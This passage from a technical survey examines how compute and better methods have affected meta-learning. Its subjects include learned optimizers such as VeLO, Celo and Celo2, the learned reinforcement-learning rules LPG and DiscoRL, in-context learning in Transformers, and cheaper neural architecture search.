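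Data and software improved over the same decades. The handwritten digits used in the 2016 experiment became a standard dataset only in 1998, and the small colour images behind AutoML-Zero's tasks date from 2009. Meta-learning needs many related tasks, and researchers can extract these from a large dataset much more easily than they can invent them one by one. Programs that compute gradients automatically also made it practical to differentiate through an entire inner loop without deriving the equations by hand. Some of this progress resulted from cheap computing, since large datasets and general-purpose software are of little use on machines too slow to handle them.

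## Scaling experiments: what more compute does to learned learning algorithms

Since 2020, teams at Google and its AI laboratory DeepMind have run meta-training experiments far larger than those of 2016, and they report that learned learning algorithms improve with scale. Most of the well-known comparisons changed the method as well as the amount of compute, so they cannot show that compute caused the improvement. A few narrower comparisons from the same projects kept the method fixed and are better evidence.

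### VeLO

The recurrent network in VeLO, the learned optimizer that Metz and colleagues meta-trained in 2022, is an LSTM with 512 units. It receives summary statistics of the weights and gradients, the current loss, and the fraction of the training run completed, so it can learn a schedule. On the networks the team examined, VeLO's steps grew quickly at the start of training and shrank near the end, although nobody had programmed either change.

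A program generated the meta-training tasks by randomly choosing a type of network, a dataset, a size and other settings. The networks included small image classifiers, language models and other learned optimizers. The program also altered some tasks, for example by delaying the gradients or using lower-precision arithmetic. This was an easy way to add variety, since no large ready-made collection of training tasks exists.

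Metz and colleagues tested VeLO on 83 tasks, each small enough to train on one chip in under an hour. They ran VeLO for 10,000 steps, then counted how many steps Adam, with the best learning rate they tried, needed to reach the same loss. If Adam needed 40,000 steps, they counted VeLO as four times faster. VeLO was faster on all 83 tasks, more than four times faster on about half of them, and more than 16 times faster on over 14%. A single run of VeLO also beat the best of 1,000 settings of NAdamW, a variant of Adam, on more than 85% of the tasks.

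VeLO did better than the group's earlier learned optimizers, but its meta-training used about 1,000 times as many tasks and 100 times as much compute, and its architecture was new. The comparison can't separate the effects of these changes, so it is unclear how much of the improvement came from scale.

Metz and colleagues had the resources for only one full-scale run. During it, they adjusted the batch size and the mix of tasks, and once went back to an earlier version because performance on some test tasks had collapsed. They describe the procedure as ad hoc and hard to replicate. A proper scaling study would have repeated the same procedure at several compute budgets and compared the results.

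Two smaller experiments kept the architecture fixed. For most of the meta-training, inner loops had at most 20,000 steps, and the resulting optimizer did badly on long training runs. Metz and colleagues then continued meta-training with inner loops of up to 200,000 steps, which was considerably slower but made the optimizer much better at long runs. The extra compute helped by allowing longer inner loops, so the gain came from compute and new tasks together.

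In the other experiment, they meta-trained VeLO further on a single task, a small Transformer that trains for 2,000 steps. After about five days on 16 chips (about 1,900 chip-hours), VeLO's advantage over Adam on that task had risen from 3.2 times to 4.2 times. The adapted optimizer also did about 10% better on a Transformer with a hidden size four times as large. This is the cleanest evidence in the project that more meta-training improves a learned optimizer, but the adapted optimizer was specialized for one kind of network, while VeLO was supposed to work on everything.

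### Where VeLO failed

VeLO did worse than well-tuned optimizers on networks with more than about 500 million parameters. On a language model with 8 billion parameters, it was unstable and did worse than an untuned optimizer that used a quarter as much data per step. Few of the meta-training tasks had involved networks with even 25 million parameters. VeLO also got worse as training runs approached 200,000 steps. In one reinforcement-learning test, a simulated four-legged robot that was supposed to learn to walk only learned to stand still.

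These failures limit VeLO's generality and also make the cost of its meta-training harder to recover, because it did worst on the very large training runs where savings could most easily have covered that cost.

The 4,000 TPU-months are about 2.9 million chip-hours. At $2.74 an hour, the October 2026 rental price of an H100, they would cost $8.0 million, rather than the roughly $3 million estimated earlier at $1 an hour. Both figures are rough because Google used idle chips from three generations, most of them designed for running finished models, and an H100 is a different kind of chip.

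The chips were also poorly suited to so many small calculations. Metz and colleagues used less than 10% of the capacity of the chips' matrix circuits, and memory speed often limited performance. GPUs did even worse because delays in starting each operation took up most of the time.

If a network takes one chip-hour to train with Adam and VeLO reaches the same loss in a quarter of that time, a user who would otherwise try 15 learning rates saves 14.75 chip-hours. About 200,000 such users would recover the 2.9 million chip-hours. A user who already knows a good learning rate saves only 0.75 chip-hours, so it would take about 3.9 million of them. Both estimates assume that VeLO's speed-up is fourfold and that its steps take no longer than Adam's.

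### The independent evaluation

*Is Scaling Learned Optimizers Worth It?* (Rezk, Antoniou and colleagues, 2023) tested VeLO on four tasks from a benchmark by the industry group MLCommons: classifying photographs, reconstructing MRI scans, predicting ad clicks and predicting molecular properties. It compared VeLO with five hand-designed optimizers, all at default settings.

Users of VeLO must enter in advance how many steps a run will last. Rezk and colleagues found that this number acts like a tunable setting, although Metz and colleagues had claimed that VeLO needs no tuning. When Rezk and colleagues entered the number of steps that fit into the time limit, VeLO reached the training target on the molecule task but not on click prediction. When they entered 75% of that number, the results were reversed.

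After a fixed number of steps, VeLO had the lowest training loss on only one of the four tasks. It also had the lowest validation loss, measured on examples kept out of training, on only one. Its steps took 39% longer than those of a hand-designed optimizer on click prediction and 18% longer on photographs, but about as long on the other two tasks.

The scores in the table are based on how long each optimizer took to reach fixed targets. An optimizer scores 1 if it is fastest on every task and 0 if it never reaches a target within the time limit.

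| Optimizer | Training targets | Validation targets |
|---|---|---|
| Adam | 1.00 | 0.24 |
| NAdamW | 0.36 | 0.49 |
| NAdam | 0.24 | 0.00 |
| VeLO | 0.19 | 0.71 |
| VeLO, with 75% of the steps entered | 0.16 | 0.74 |
| Two versions of gradient descent with momentum | 0.00 | 0.00 |

Although Metz and colleagues had meta-trained VeLO to reduce training loss, it was far behind Adam on the training targets. It was the best on the validation targets, which matter more to most users. Rezk and colleagues suspect this was partly accidental. VeLO fitted the training data less closely and completed fewer steps because some of them were slower, which may have protected it from overfitting.

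Their conclusion that most of the big claims about VeLO are in doubt seems fair for speed and tuning but somewhat harsh overall, given the validation scores. The comparison also depends on how well the competing optimizers are tuned. The molecule task was VeLO's weakest in the MLCommons tests that Metz and colleagues ran, where it did about as well as the median of 20 Adam runs with different settings. Rezk and colleagues ran Adam once per trial at its default settings, and VeLO reached a lower training loss on that task than any other optimizer.

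Neither study compares VeLO with a version meta-trained with less compute. Rezk and colleagues tested whether the finished optimizer was worth 4,000 TPU-months, and their results suggest that it was not, at least on tasks unlike those in its meta-training. VeLO could still be much better than the same design meta-trained for 40 TPU-months.

### The Learned Policy Gradient

In reinforcement learning, an agent acts in an environment and receives rewards. Its policy gives the probability of each action. Most algorithms also train a value function, which predicts how much reward will follow from a given situation. These predictions help show whether an action turned out better than expected. Researchers normally hand-write the formulas for updating the policy and the predictions.

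Oh, Hessel and colleagues (2020), in *Discovering Reinforcement Learning Algorithms*, replaced both formulas with one trained network, the Learned Policy Gradient (LPG). The agent produces a policy π and a list of 30 numbers, **y**, with no assigned meaning. An LSTM reads the agent's recent experience backwards and produces two outputs, which change the agent's weights θ as follows:

Δθ ∝ π̂ · ∇ log π(action) − α · ∇*D*(**y**, **ŷ**)

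The first output, π̂, determines how the policy is adjusted. A positive value makes the agent more likely to repeat the action it took, and a negative value makes it less likely. The other output, **ŷ**, is a target for the 30 numbers, and *D* measures how far the agent's own numbers are from that target. The LSTM's inputs are rewards, the ends of episodes, the probabilities of the chosen actions and the 30 numbers. They don't include the agent's observations, so the same rule can train agents in very different environments.

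Meta-training used 15 toy environments. Ten were small grids in which the agent collects objects, and five were chains in which the first choice determines a reward many steps later. At any time, 960 agents were learning. After every five updates, the program computed a meta-gradient for the LSTM from the agents' rewards and averaged it over all the agents.

The 30 numbers had no meaning at first, but through the outer loop's training they came to represent something like a value function, a central idea in reinforcement learning. A small network could recover the true values from them almost as well as from the output of a standard hand-designed method, and better for shorter time horizons.

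Oh and colleagues then used the rule to train agents on 57 Atari games, which are far more complex than the grids. The agents did better than humans on 14 of them. Overall, LPG was still behind A2C, a standard hand-designed algorithm, though it beat A2C on most of the toy environments.

To see how LPG depends on its training environments, Oh and colleagues repeated the meta-training with fewer of them. The number of Atari games on which the agents beat humans rose quickly with the number of environments. The method stayed fixed, so this is evidence about scale. The type of environment also mattered, and adding the chain environments helped a great deal. Oh and colleagues suggest that a small, carefully chosen set might be enough, which would make good environments more important than a large budget.

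Other tests changed the method instead, and at this scale its details determined whether the experiment worked at all. Removing the terms that kept the two outputs from becoming extreme made meta-training very unstable, as did using fixed learning rates for the agents. A version of LPG with an ordinary value function was stable but learned a worse rule.

Meta-training took about 24 hours on a TPU with 16 cores. That is 384 core-hours, compared with VeLO's 2.9 million chip-hours, and would cost about $1,050 even if each core cost as much to rent as an H100. The experiment was still large by 1990s standards. The LSTM has about 270,000 weights and processed roughly 10¹⁰ steps of experience, which takes about 1.6 × 10¹⁶ FLOP. A workstation running at 10⁸ FLOP/s would have needed five years for the LSTM alone, not counting simulating the environments or training the agents. Because the agents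 learn independently, a hundred workstations could have done this part in under three weeks. A rich laboratory could perhaps have run the experiment once.

### DiscoRL

Oh, Kemaev and colleagues (2025) published DiscoRL, the successor to LPG, in *Nature*. Like LPG, it lets the agent make predictions without assigned meanings. A trained network, the meta-network, replaces the hand-written loss. It takes in the agent's predictions and rewards and defines the loss that the agent reduces. Its weights are random at first, so the agents initially follow a random learning rule.

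A large population of agents shares the meta-network. Each agent learns in its own environment, and the outer loop adjusts the meta-network with meta-gradients, as in LPG. After meta-training, the meta-network stays fixed and can train new agents in environments that were not part of meta-training.

DiscoRL outperforms or roughly matches the best hand-designed algorithms on several difficult benchmarks, whereas LPG had fallen short of A2C on Atari. Five years of cheaper computing can't take all the credit, because DiscoRL also replaced the toy environments with complex games and changed the design of the learning rule and the software. The extra compute went into harder environments and larger agents. The number of agents does not seem to have grown much, since LPG already had 960 and DiscoRL's system handles hundreds.

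New methods also made that scale possible. Oh and colleagues fit the meta-gradient calculation into memory by using mixed-mode differentiation, recomputing intermediate results, lowering the precision of some numbers and moving data off the chips until it was needed. Without these techniques, the same hardware budget would have paid for a smaller experiment.

Oh and colleagues also compared two versions of the DiscoRL rule, meta-trained at different scales. They trained Disco57 on 57 Atari games, and Disco103 on those games plus two other collections, ProcGen and DMLab-30, for a total of 103 environments. They tested both rules on three games that neither had been trained on: Crafter, a survival game; NetHack, in which the player explores a dungeon; and Sokoban, a puzzle about pushing boxes.

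They report that the rule improves with the number, variety and complexity of the training environments, and with total experience. In a commentary on the work, *AI that develops its own algorithms*, Lehman (2025) also singles out the number of distinct environments. Disco57 and Disco103 were produced by the same method, so comparing them gives much better evidence about scale than comparing LPG with DiscoRL.

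The cause of the improvement is still uncertain because several things changed at once. Disco103 was trained on more environments, but also on new kinds. One of these, ProcGen, generates its levels by program, as do the test environments Crafter and NetHack, so Disco103 may have done better partly because its training was more like the tests. Adding 46 more Atari-style games would have been a stricter test of whether the number of environments matters. Isolating the effect of compute would require keeping the environments the same and varying only the length of meta-training.

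One advantage of DiscoRL over VeLO is that its rule still works when agents have many more parameters and much more data than the agents in its meta-training. If this holds widely, researchers can do the compute-intensive meta-training on small agents and make up for that compute when they use the rule to train large ones.

It is also unclear whether the meta-gradient is the best use of a large budget. In *How Should We Meta-Learn Reinforcement Learning Algorithms?*, Goldie, Wang and colleagues (2025) describe a severe lack of comparisons between ways of meta-learning such rules and carry out their own. They recommend, among other things, training a second network to imitate a learned algorithm, which often gives a better result than the original. They also suggest that many systems could use language models to propose new algorithms. Improvements of this kind need little extra compute, so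 a project that only scales up one method may miss them.

### Learning algorithms inside Transformers

VeLO and DiscoRL change the weights of another network, but meta-training can also produce an in-context learner like the LSTM of 2001. In *General-Purpose In-Context Learning by Meta-Learning Transformers*, Kirsch, Harrison and colleagues (2022) asked how varied a network's meta-training must be for it to learn in context on unfamiliar data.

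They created thousands of tasks from MNIST, the standard dataset of handwritten digits. For each task they multiplied the pixels of every image by the same random matrix, which scrambles the image, and shuffled the labels, so that every 3 might now be labelled 7. A Transformer read a sequence of scrambled images, each with the correct label of the previous one, and predicted the label of the latest image. The outer loop adjusted its weights to reduce the total error over the sequence:

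*J*(θ) = average over tasks of Σⱼ loss(prediction for *x*ⱼ given the first *j* − 1 examples, *y*ⱼ)

A network can reduce this error by memorizing every scrambling it meets in training. It can also learn to work out the labels from the examples, which is harder but works for any scrambling. Kirsch and colleagues varied the number of tasks and observed three phases:

- With few tasks, the Transformer memorized them. It was accurate from the first image and did not improve over the sequence.
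- With more tasks, it used the examples to recognize which of its training tasks it was facing. It then improved over the sequence, but not on new tasks.
- With at least 2¹³, or 8,192, tasks, it learned from the examples even when the scrambling was new. It also worked on Fashion-MNIST, a dataset of clothing images that it had never encountered.

The Transformer also had to be large enough. For comparison, Kirsch and colleagues trained an ordinary classifier that receives one image at a time and so has no examples in its input to learn from. The number of tasks this classifier could handle grew only in proportion to its size, while a Transformer above a threshold size could handle a seemingly unlimited number.

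This is the clearest scaling result of these experiments, because only the number of tasks changed while the network and the training method stayed the same. But the tasks took almost no compute to make. The researchers needed one small dataset and a random number generator, and scrambling an image takes about 1.2 million FLOP, which a 1990s workstation could have done in about a hundredth of a second. The result depended more on the idea of producing tasks this way, and on a network that could make use of them.

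*Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers* (2026) studies these transitions in more detail, distinguishing four phases and attributing the thresholds between them to different causes. One threshold depends on which solution forms faster during training, and another on the capacity of the part of the network that recognizes familiar tasks. The figure of 8,192 is therefore probably specific to the network and tasks that Kirsch and colleagues used.

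### Memory size and the older LSTM

Kirsch and colleagues also tested other methods on the same problem. Each method was given 99 labelled examples and had to classify the 100th. Random guessing would be right 10% of the time. The methods that use meta-training were meta-trained on scrambled MNIST tasks.

| Method | MNIST | Fashion-MNIST | CIFAR-10 (small colour photographs) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient descent | 70.3% | 50.8% | 14.8% |
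| MAML | 53.7% | 48.4% | 17.4% |
| LSTM | 25.4% | 28.1% | 12.1% |
| Transformer | 73.7% | 62.2% | 19.4% |
| VSML, an in-context learner with more built-in structure | 79.0% | 68.5% | 24.1% |

The LSTM result is close to a test of an early method on modern hardware. In 2022, an LSTM trained on thousands of tasks to learn in context, an approach from 2001, classified about a quarter of MNIST images correctly, while the Transformer classified almost three quarters. More compute and more tasks were therefore not enough to make the LSTM perform well, at least at the size tested.

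Kirsch and colleagues attribute the difference to memory. An in-context learner has to store everything it has learned about a task in its state, the numbers it carries from one example to the next. They found that performance depended more on the size of this state than on the number of weights, which usually limits a neural network.

An LSTM with *n* units has a state of 2*n* numbers but needs about 4*n*² weights to connect the units, so doubling the state quadruples the weights. A Transformer keeps a record of every example it has read. With four layers of 256 units and 100 examples, the record contains about 205,000 numbers, while the network has about 3 million weights. An LSTM with a state of that size would need about 42 billion weights. In principle, a larger compute budget could make up for the LSTM's design, but it would have to be about 13,000 times as large.

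Built-in structure still helped. VSML, which reuses a small set of weights in many places, did better than the Transformer on all three datasets. None of the methods learned much about CIFAR-10 from 99 examples, so the term "general-purpose" needs qualifying.

### Why in-context learning is cheaper to scale

In-context learning avoids much of the computation needed to train an optimizer like VeLO. Its inner loop is a single pass through a sequence instead of thousands of weight updates, and during training a Transformer can compute its predictions after one, two or 99 examples in parallel. Ordinary backpropagation gives the outer update.

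For the Transformer with 3 million weights, a sequence of 100 examples takes about 1.9 × 10⁹ FLOP. If meta-training required ten million sequences, it would have taken a 1990s workstation about six years, compared with about five hours at 10¹² FLOP/s. Kirsch and colleagues found the thresholds by repeating the experiment with different numbers of tasks and network sizes, which cheap computing made easy.

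Large language models also learn in context, without separate meta-training. During pretraining, a model predicts the next token in a huge collection of text. Documents often contain patterns that help predict what comes later, such as a list of words with their translations, so a model that picks up these patterns as it goes through a document makes fewer errors. Pretraining therefore works as an outer loop, and each document as a short inner loop. Kirsch and colleagues note that such models can already learn many concepts from demonstrations.

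This may be the most widely used form of meta-learning, and its extra cost is close to zero, since developers pay for pretraining anyway. Training a current model costs far more than VeLO's meta-training did, but it is hard to tell how much of the ability comes from that spending. Text isn't divided into a known number of tasks, so researchers can't count the tasks and look for a threshold, as Kirsch and colleagues did with scrambled digits. Larger models also usually train on more text, which makes the effects of model size and data hard to separate.

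## Efficiency experiments: how new methods cut the compute needed

VeLO's meta-training in 2022 took 4,000 TPU-months. By 2026, researchers were meta-training learned optimizers in a few hours on one GPU, and some of these could train language models too large for VeLO. At the growth rates for GPUs, the computing a dollar buys grew only 2.5 to 4 times over those four years. Most of the saving therefore came from better methods or narrower goals, and the experiments make it possible to partly separate the two.

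### Celo

In *Celo*, Moudgil, Knyazev and colleagues (2025) tried to build the best learned optimizer they could with 24 hours on a single GPU. In their optimizer, a small network computes a change for each weight, and an LSTM scheduler produces one number that scales all the changes. The scheduler receives only the loss and how much of the run is complete, whereas VeLO's LSTM also receives statistics about each block of weights.

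The meta-training tasks were tiny. In each, a network with 32 hidden units learned to classify 8-by-8-pixel images from one of four datasets, in an inner loop of at most 2,000 steps. Moudgil and colleagues used persistent evolution strategies, which adjust the rule every 50 inner steps, while Metz and colleagues trained VeLO with ordinary evolution strategies, which adjust it once per complete inner loop. Adjusting the rule before the inner loop ends usually biases it towards quick gains. The persistent version avoids this by keeping a running total of its random changes to the rule, so a loss late in the run still counts for or against a change made early on.

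A learned optimizer trained on only four tasks easily becomes specialized to them. Task augmentation counters this by creating extra tasks, which need almost no extra compute. It stores each weight as *u* but uses τ*u* in the network, with a new τ between 0.001 and 1,000 for each inner loop. Dividing the starting weights by τ leaves the network's initial outputs unchanged but changes how training proceeds. In the one-weight example, each step of gradient descent multiplies the distance from the answer by 1 − 2ατ². A learning rate of 0.5 reaches the answer in one step when τ = 1 but triples the distance at every step when τ = 2, so the outer loop has to find a rule that works for both.

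Moudgil and colleagues also split meta-training into two stages. They trained the update rule first, then froze it and trained the scheduler.

The researchers tested the resulting optimizer on 17 unfamiliar tasks, with three runs of 2,000 steps on each. They scored each run by dividing the final loss of the best Adam run by that of the optimizer under test, so a score above 1 means a lower loss than Adam's. They then dropped the highest and lowest quarters of the scores and averaged the rest.

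| Version | Meta-training | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Celo | 24 GPU-hours | 1.20 |
| Without task augmentation | 24 GPU-hours | 1.07 |
| Scheduler output used directly, not as an exponent | 24 GPU-hours | 1.07 |
| Adam's update rule in place of the learned one | 24 GPU-hours | 1.06 |
| Without the scheduler | 24 GPU-hours | 0.99 |
| Both parts trained together | 24 GPU-hours | 0.89 |
| VeLO's design | 24 GPU-hours | 0.96 |
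| VeLO as released | 4,000 TPU-months | 1.41 |

Training both parts together caused the biggest drop in performance. That version did worse than the one with no scheduler because it quickly overfitted the four tasks. The separate drops add up to far more than Celo's lead over VeLO's design, so the components depend on each other and we can't assign each a share of the gain.

The last two rows compare VeLO's design at a small compute budget and at full scale, which earlier studies of VeLO did not do. The score rose from 0.96 to 1.41, and Celo's design changes closed just over half of that gap without extra compute. However, the two versions of VeLO differed in more than compute. The released, full-scale version also had task augmentation and far more training tasks, including the kinds used in this test.

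Celo beat VeLO at an equal budget but trailed the VeLO version Google released. It also beat all 15 hand-designed optimizers in the comparison, although each had at least ten tuning runs per task. On average, it reached Adam's final loss in a little over half as many steps.

Celo's steps are slow, though. On one image-recognition Transformer, a step took 39 milliseconds with Celo and 7 with Adam. Even with its average saving in steps, Celo would take about three times as long overall. Counting operations suggests an overhead of only 38% at that batch size, so most of the delay must come from something other than arithmetic. Celo was also unstable on larger tasks from the MLCommons benchmark. A version that combined Adam's update rule with the learned scheduler trained those networks, but its final results were worse than those of well-tuned optimizers.

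### What the ratio of 120,000 compares

VeLO's 2.9 million chip-hours are roughly 120,000 times Celo's 24. At Schmidhuber's rate of a tenfold fall in computing costs every five years, a reduction that large would take about 25 years. But the two totals count hours on different chips, and the finished optimizers did not perform equally well, with VeLO scoring 1.41 and Celo 1.20.

It also counts only one of Celo's meta-training runs. Moudgil and colleagues tried five learning rates with three random seeds each, which raises the total to as much as 360 GPU-hours and lowers the ratio to about 8,000. They report results for roughly 25 versions of Celo and its competitors. If each version took as many runs, the published study used up to 9,000 GPU-hours, and VeLO's meta-training took about 320 times as much. That saving is still large, equal to 17 years of falling prices at the rate for machine-learning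 GPUs, or about 12 and a half years at Schmidhuber's faster rate.

Celo also benefited from earlier work by the VeLO project, which supplied the training tasks, the test tasks, task augmentation and the tuned results for Adam. But VeLO's total of 4,000 TPU-months leaves out its own smaller trial runs.

Another experiment suggests that a better design also makes extra compute more useful. Moudgil and colleagues meta-trained Celo and a small version of VeLO with inner loops of up to 5,000 steps, then tested both on 10,000-step runs. Celo scored 1.85 and the small VeLO scored 0.34.

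### μLO and the problem of width

A rule meta-trained on small networks often fails on wider ones. If a unit adds up the signals from *n* inputs, and every weight moves by the same small amount in whichever direction raises the output, the output changes in proportion to *n*. A step that suits a network with 100 units per layer is therefore ten times too large for one with 1,000.

Maximal update parametrization, or μP, corrects for this by scaling each layer's starting weights and step sizes according to its width. Researchers developed it to tune Adam's settings on a small network and reuse them on a large one. *μLO* (Thérien, Joseph and colleagues, 2024) applied it to learned optimizers and reported better results on wider networks. The optimizers also worked on networks five times deeper and training runs 25 times longer than those in meta-training. The theory behind μP concerns width,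 so it does not obviously explain the gains on deeper networks and longer runs.

A team without μP could try to get the same result by meta-training on wide networks, but that takes much more compute. Thérien and colleagues derived the correct scaling mathematically for two existing learned-optimizer designs, which gave them part of what VeLO's meta-training tried to learn from examples.

### The 2026 successors

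*Celo2* (Moudgil, Knyazev and Belilovsky, 2026) reduced meta-training to 4.5 hours on one GPU, partly by learning less. The learned network decides only the direction of each update, and the user chooses the step size and its schedule. Celo2 then rescales every update to a standard size. For weight matrices, it also evens out the strength of the update's different directions, a technique called orthogonalization. It uses Adam for biases and similar weights.

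Celo2 remained stable when training a language model with 1.3 billion weights, about 540,000 times as many as the networks in its meta-training had. It reached a lower loss on that model than both VeLO and AdamW, a standard variant of Adam. On an image-recognition task, it matched VeLO's final loss in about half the steps, even though VeLO's meta-training had included the same dataset and type of network.

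For the ablations, Moudgil and colleagues trained a language model with 30 million weights, using a version of Celo2 without orthogonalization or Adam. The model's validation loss was 3.81. It rose to 4.42 without task augmentation and to 3.96 without the rescaling. Using a learned network with four hidden units per layer instead of eight gave a loss of 4.13, and networks with more than eight were also slightly worse.

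Celo2's orthogonalization step comes from Muon, a hand-designed optimizer from 2024. In one test, Moudgil and colleagues set up the two optimizers to differ only in what they orthogonalized, which was a running average of past gradients for Muon and the output of a learned network for Celo2. On a model with 124 million weights, the final losses were 3.3564 for Muon and 3.3559 for Celo2, a difference too small to mean much in a single comparison. Much of Celo2's strength at scale may therefore come from its hand-designed parts.

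Meta-training Celo2 took surprisingly little compute, about 3 × 10¹⁴ FLOP. The training made 100,000 outer updates, each with 50 inner steps on eight tasks, and evolution strategies run every task twice. That makes 80 million inner steps of roughly 4 million FLOP each, including the learned rule and the orthogonalization. A 1990s workstation running at 10⁸ FLOP/s would have needed a little over five weeks. The modern GPU took 4.5 hours, running at well under a thousandth of its peak speed.

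In *Efficient Long-Horizon Learning for Learned Optimization*, Huang, Thérien and colleagues (2026) confirm that arithmetic is not the bottleneck. Their meta-training took nearly as long on an H100 GPU as on the less powerful L40S, because CPU operations and data movement caused most of the delay.

Huang and colleagues developed ELO to prepare optimizers for long training runs without running long inner loops. ELO saves the learner's state at the point where its loss was lowest. The next inner loop starts from that state with a probability of 80%, and otherwise from scratch. Because each loop can continue from an earlier one, the optimizer trains on steps far beyond the 2,000 in a single loop. With the probability of starting from the saved state set to 90%, some learners got past step 91,000.

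Restarting alone made meta-training unstable because the untrained rule was applied to the difficult late stages too soon. Huang and colleagues had the rule imitate a hand-designed optimizer at first. That optimizer initially updates the learner's weights, and the learned rule gradually takes over. The imitation loss has separate terms for the direction and size of each change, with direction counted more heavily.

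The effect was clearest for the simplest rule tested. An image-recognition Transformer trained with this rule reached 32.1% accuracy after standard meta-training of the rule and 75.2% after ELO, compared with 74.0% for AdamW. ELO took 36% longer than standard meta-training (4 hours 23 minutes instead of 3 hours 14 minutes). An older technique that gradually lengthens the inner loops reached 67.7% with only 5% more time.

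ELO applied to Celo2 beat Muon on language models with 30 million and 124 million weights but lost to it at 1.3 billion. Huang and colleagues consider larger-scale meta-training crucial for optimizers that work more broadly, but they had too little compute to try it.

Of these optimizers, the one in *Lightweight and Versatile Learned Optimization by Recombination of Gradient History* (Choi, Maulana and Jung, October 2026) took the least compute to meta-train. Meta-training took 0.87 hours on a B200 chip and only 64 outer updates. The optimizer stores averages of past gradients over different periods, and a network sets how much each average contributes to the next step. Groups of up to 256 weights share the same settings.

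On a small language model, the optimizer ended with a loss 0.4% below Adam's, but each step took 2.3 times as long when it handled all the weights. Its advantage was clearer on a larger set of tasks, but Choi and colleagues ran Adam only at its default settings. Its stored gradients also take up more than eight times as much memory as Adam's.

| Optimizer | Meta-training | Step size | Comparison with hand-designed optimizers |
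|---|---|---|---|
| VeLO | 2.9 million chip-hours | Learned | Faster than Adam on 83 small tasks, worse than tuned optimizers above 500 million weights |
| Celo | Under 24 GPU-hours | Learned | Better than Adam on 17 small tasks, unstable on larger ones |
| Celo2 | 4.5 GPU-hours | Set by user | Better than AdamW at 1.3 billion weights, level with Muon at 124 million |
| Celo2 with ELO | 6.4 GPU-hours | Set by user | Better than Muon at 124 million weights, worse at 1.3 billion |
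| Choi and colleagues | 0.87 GPU-hours | Learned | Better than untuned Adam on small networks |

Setting Celo2's step size by hand shifts some of the compute from meta-training to tuning by the user. Training a model with 1.3 billion weights on 13 billion tokens takes about 10²⁰ FLOP, or 71 hours on an H100 at 40% of its peak speed. A user who tries seven step sizes, as Moudgil and colleagues usually did, needs about 500 GPU-hours, over 100 times the compute used to meta-train Celo2. Adam needs similar tuning, so Celo2 is no worse than Adam here, but unlike VeLO it is not designed to make such tuning unnecessary.

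### Mixed-mode differentiation

Memory is a separate problem for researchers who differentiate through the inner loop, as in DiscoRL. Kemaev and colleagues found that standard software wastes much of the memory it uses, and that reordering the calculation produces the same meta-gradient with far less.

The inner loop already uses the gradient of the loss at every step. To work out how a change in the rule affects later steps, the outer loop needs the derivatives of that gradient. These second derivatives form a square table, the Hessian **H**, with one row and one column per weight. The table is far too large to store, but the backward pass only needs its product with **v**, a list of numbers that describes how the final loss depends on the current weights.

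Backpropagation, also called reverse mode, has to store intermediate values, while forward mode does not, because it computes derivatives alongside the calculation. Standard programs apply reverse mode to a gradient that was itself computed in reverse mode, so they store the intermediate values of both passes.

Kemaev and colleagues use the fact that the Hessian of a smooth loss is symmetric:

**v**ᵀ**H** = (**Hv**)ᵀ

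The backward pass has to compute the left-hand side. The right-hand side is how fast the gradient changes as the weights move in the direction **v**. Forward mode can compute this without storing the intermediate values of the inner gradient calculation. For example, if the loss is *x*²*y*, the Hessian at *x* = 1, *y* = 2 has the rows (4, 2) and (2, 0). With **v** = (1, 0), both sides give 4 and 2.

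The compiler does not find this shortcut automatically because the Hessian never appears explicitly in the program. Kemaev and colleagues expose the Hessian by computing the gradient first and passing it to the update rule as a separate input. The change takes only a few lines of code.

In a representative experiment, the method used up to 95% less active memory and 25% less time. The weights and saved checkpoints still take up memory, so the total memory saving depends on their share of it. The result is exact apart from rounding, so this is a clearer example of algorithmic efficiency than Celo, where the quality of the optimizer changed along with the compute used.

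Memory per dollar on Nvidia's data-centre chips has grown by 9% a year, so a tenfold saving in memory equals about 27 years of falling prices, while the saving in time equals about ten months. The method relies on the symmetry of second derivatives, a classical result, and on an efficient way to multiply by a Hessian that dates from 1994. Yet every open-source program for meta-gradients that Kemaev and colleagues checked used the wasteful order.

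### Simulators on the accelerator

In reinforcement learning, the simulated environment can take more time to run than the network. The environment traditionally runs on a CPU and the network on a GPU, so observations and actions have to move between them at every step. Rewriting the simulator in JAX lets both run on the same chip, with thousands of copies of the environment running at once. Moudgil and colleagues used JAX simulators to test Celo2 on reinforcement learning.

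*Discovered Policy Optimisation* (Lu et al., 2022) used the approach for meta-learning. An outer loop evolved the part of a learning rule that keeps a new policy from moving too far from the old one. The researchers then examined the learned function and wrote a short formula with the same main features, which anyone can use without rerunning the outer loop.

Other groups turned fast simulators into general tools. *XLand-MiniGrid* (2023) provides millions of small grid-world tasks and runs millions of steps per second. The *minimax* library (2023) trains agents on environments that become harder as the agents improve, and is up to 120 times faster than earlier implementations.

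These gains depend on both hardware and ideas. The software produced the speed-up, but only because GPUs already offered cheap parallel arithmetic that the old simulators could not use. In terms of *E* = *S* × *P* × *A*, a rewritten simulator lets reinforcement learning benefit from growth in *P* that had previously benefited only the network. But simulators must first be rewritten, and those with many special cases are hard to express as identical operations on large arrays.

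### Architecture search

The compute needed for architecture search fell in the same way several years earlier, so the outcome is easier to judge. In *Neural Architecture Search with Reinforcement Learning* (2017), Zoph and Le had a recurrent network propose designs for image classifiers. Their system trained each design, measured its accuracy and used the result to improve the next proposals. It trained 12,800 designs on 800 GPUs over 28 days, or 22,400 GPU-days.

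A year later, Zoph and colleagues searched for a small building block and repeated it to form a full network. Their search, NASNet, took 2,000 GPU-days, an 11-fold reduction. Some of that came from faster GPUs, and the team attributed only about a factor of seven to the method.

The largest saving in compute came from sharing weights between candidate designs instead of training each one separately. In ENAS (2018), Pham and colleagues built one large network that contains every candidate as a part, so a new candidate can use the network's existing weights and be tested almost immediately. The search took 0.45 days on one GPU, about 50,000 times less GPU time than the 2017 search.

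DARTS, which Liu, Simonyan and Yang published the same year, replaces the choice between operations with a weighted mixture:

output = Σᵢ *p*ᵢ · *o*ᵢ(*x*)

Each *o*ᵢ is one candidate operation, such as a type of convolution, and the weights *p*ᵢ add up to 1. Since the weights can vary smoothly, the outer loop can adjust them with a meta-gradient, which DARTS approximates using a single inner training step. At the end, the program keeps the operations with the largest weights. The search took 4 GPU-days, or 1.5 with a cruder approximation.

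| Method | Search cost in GPU-days | Error on CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|
| NASNet | 2,000 | 2.65% |
| ENAS | 0.45 | 2.89% |
| DARTS | 4 | 2.76% |
| Random search, as tested with DARTS | 4 | 3.29% |

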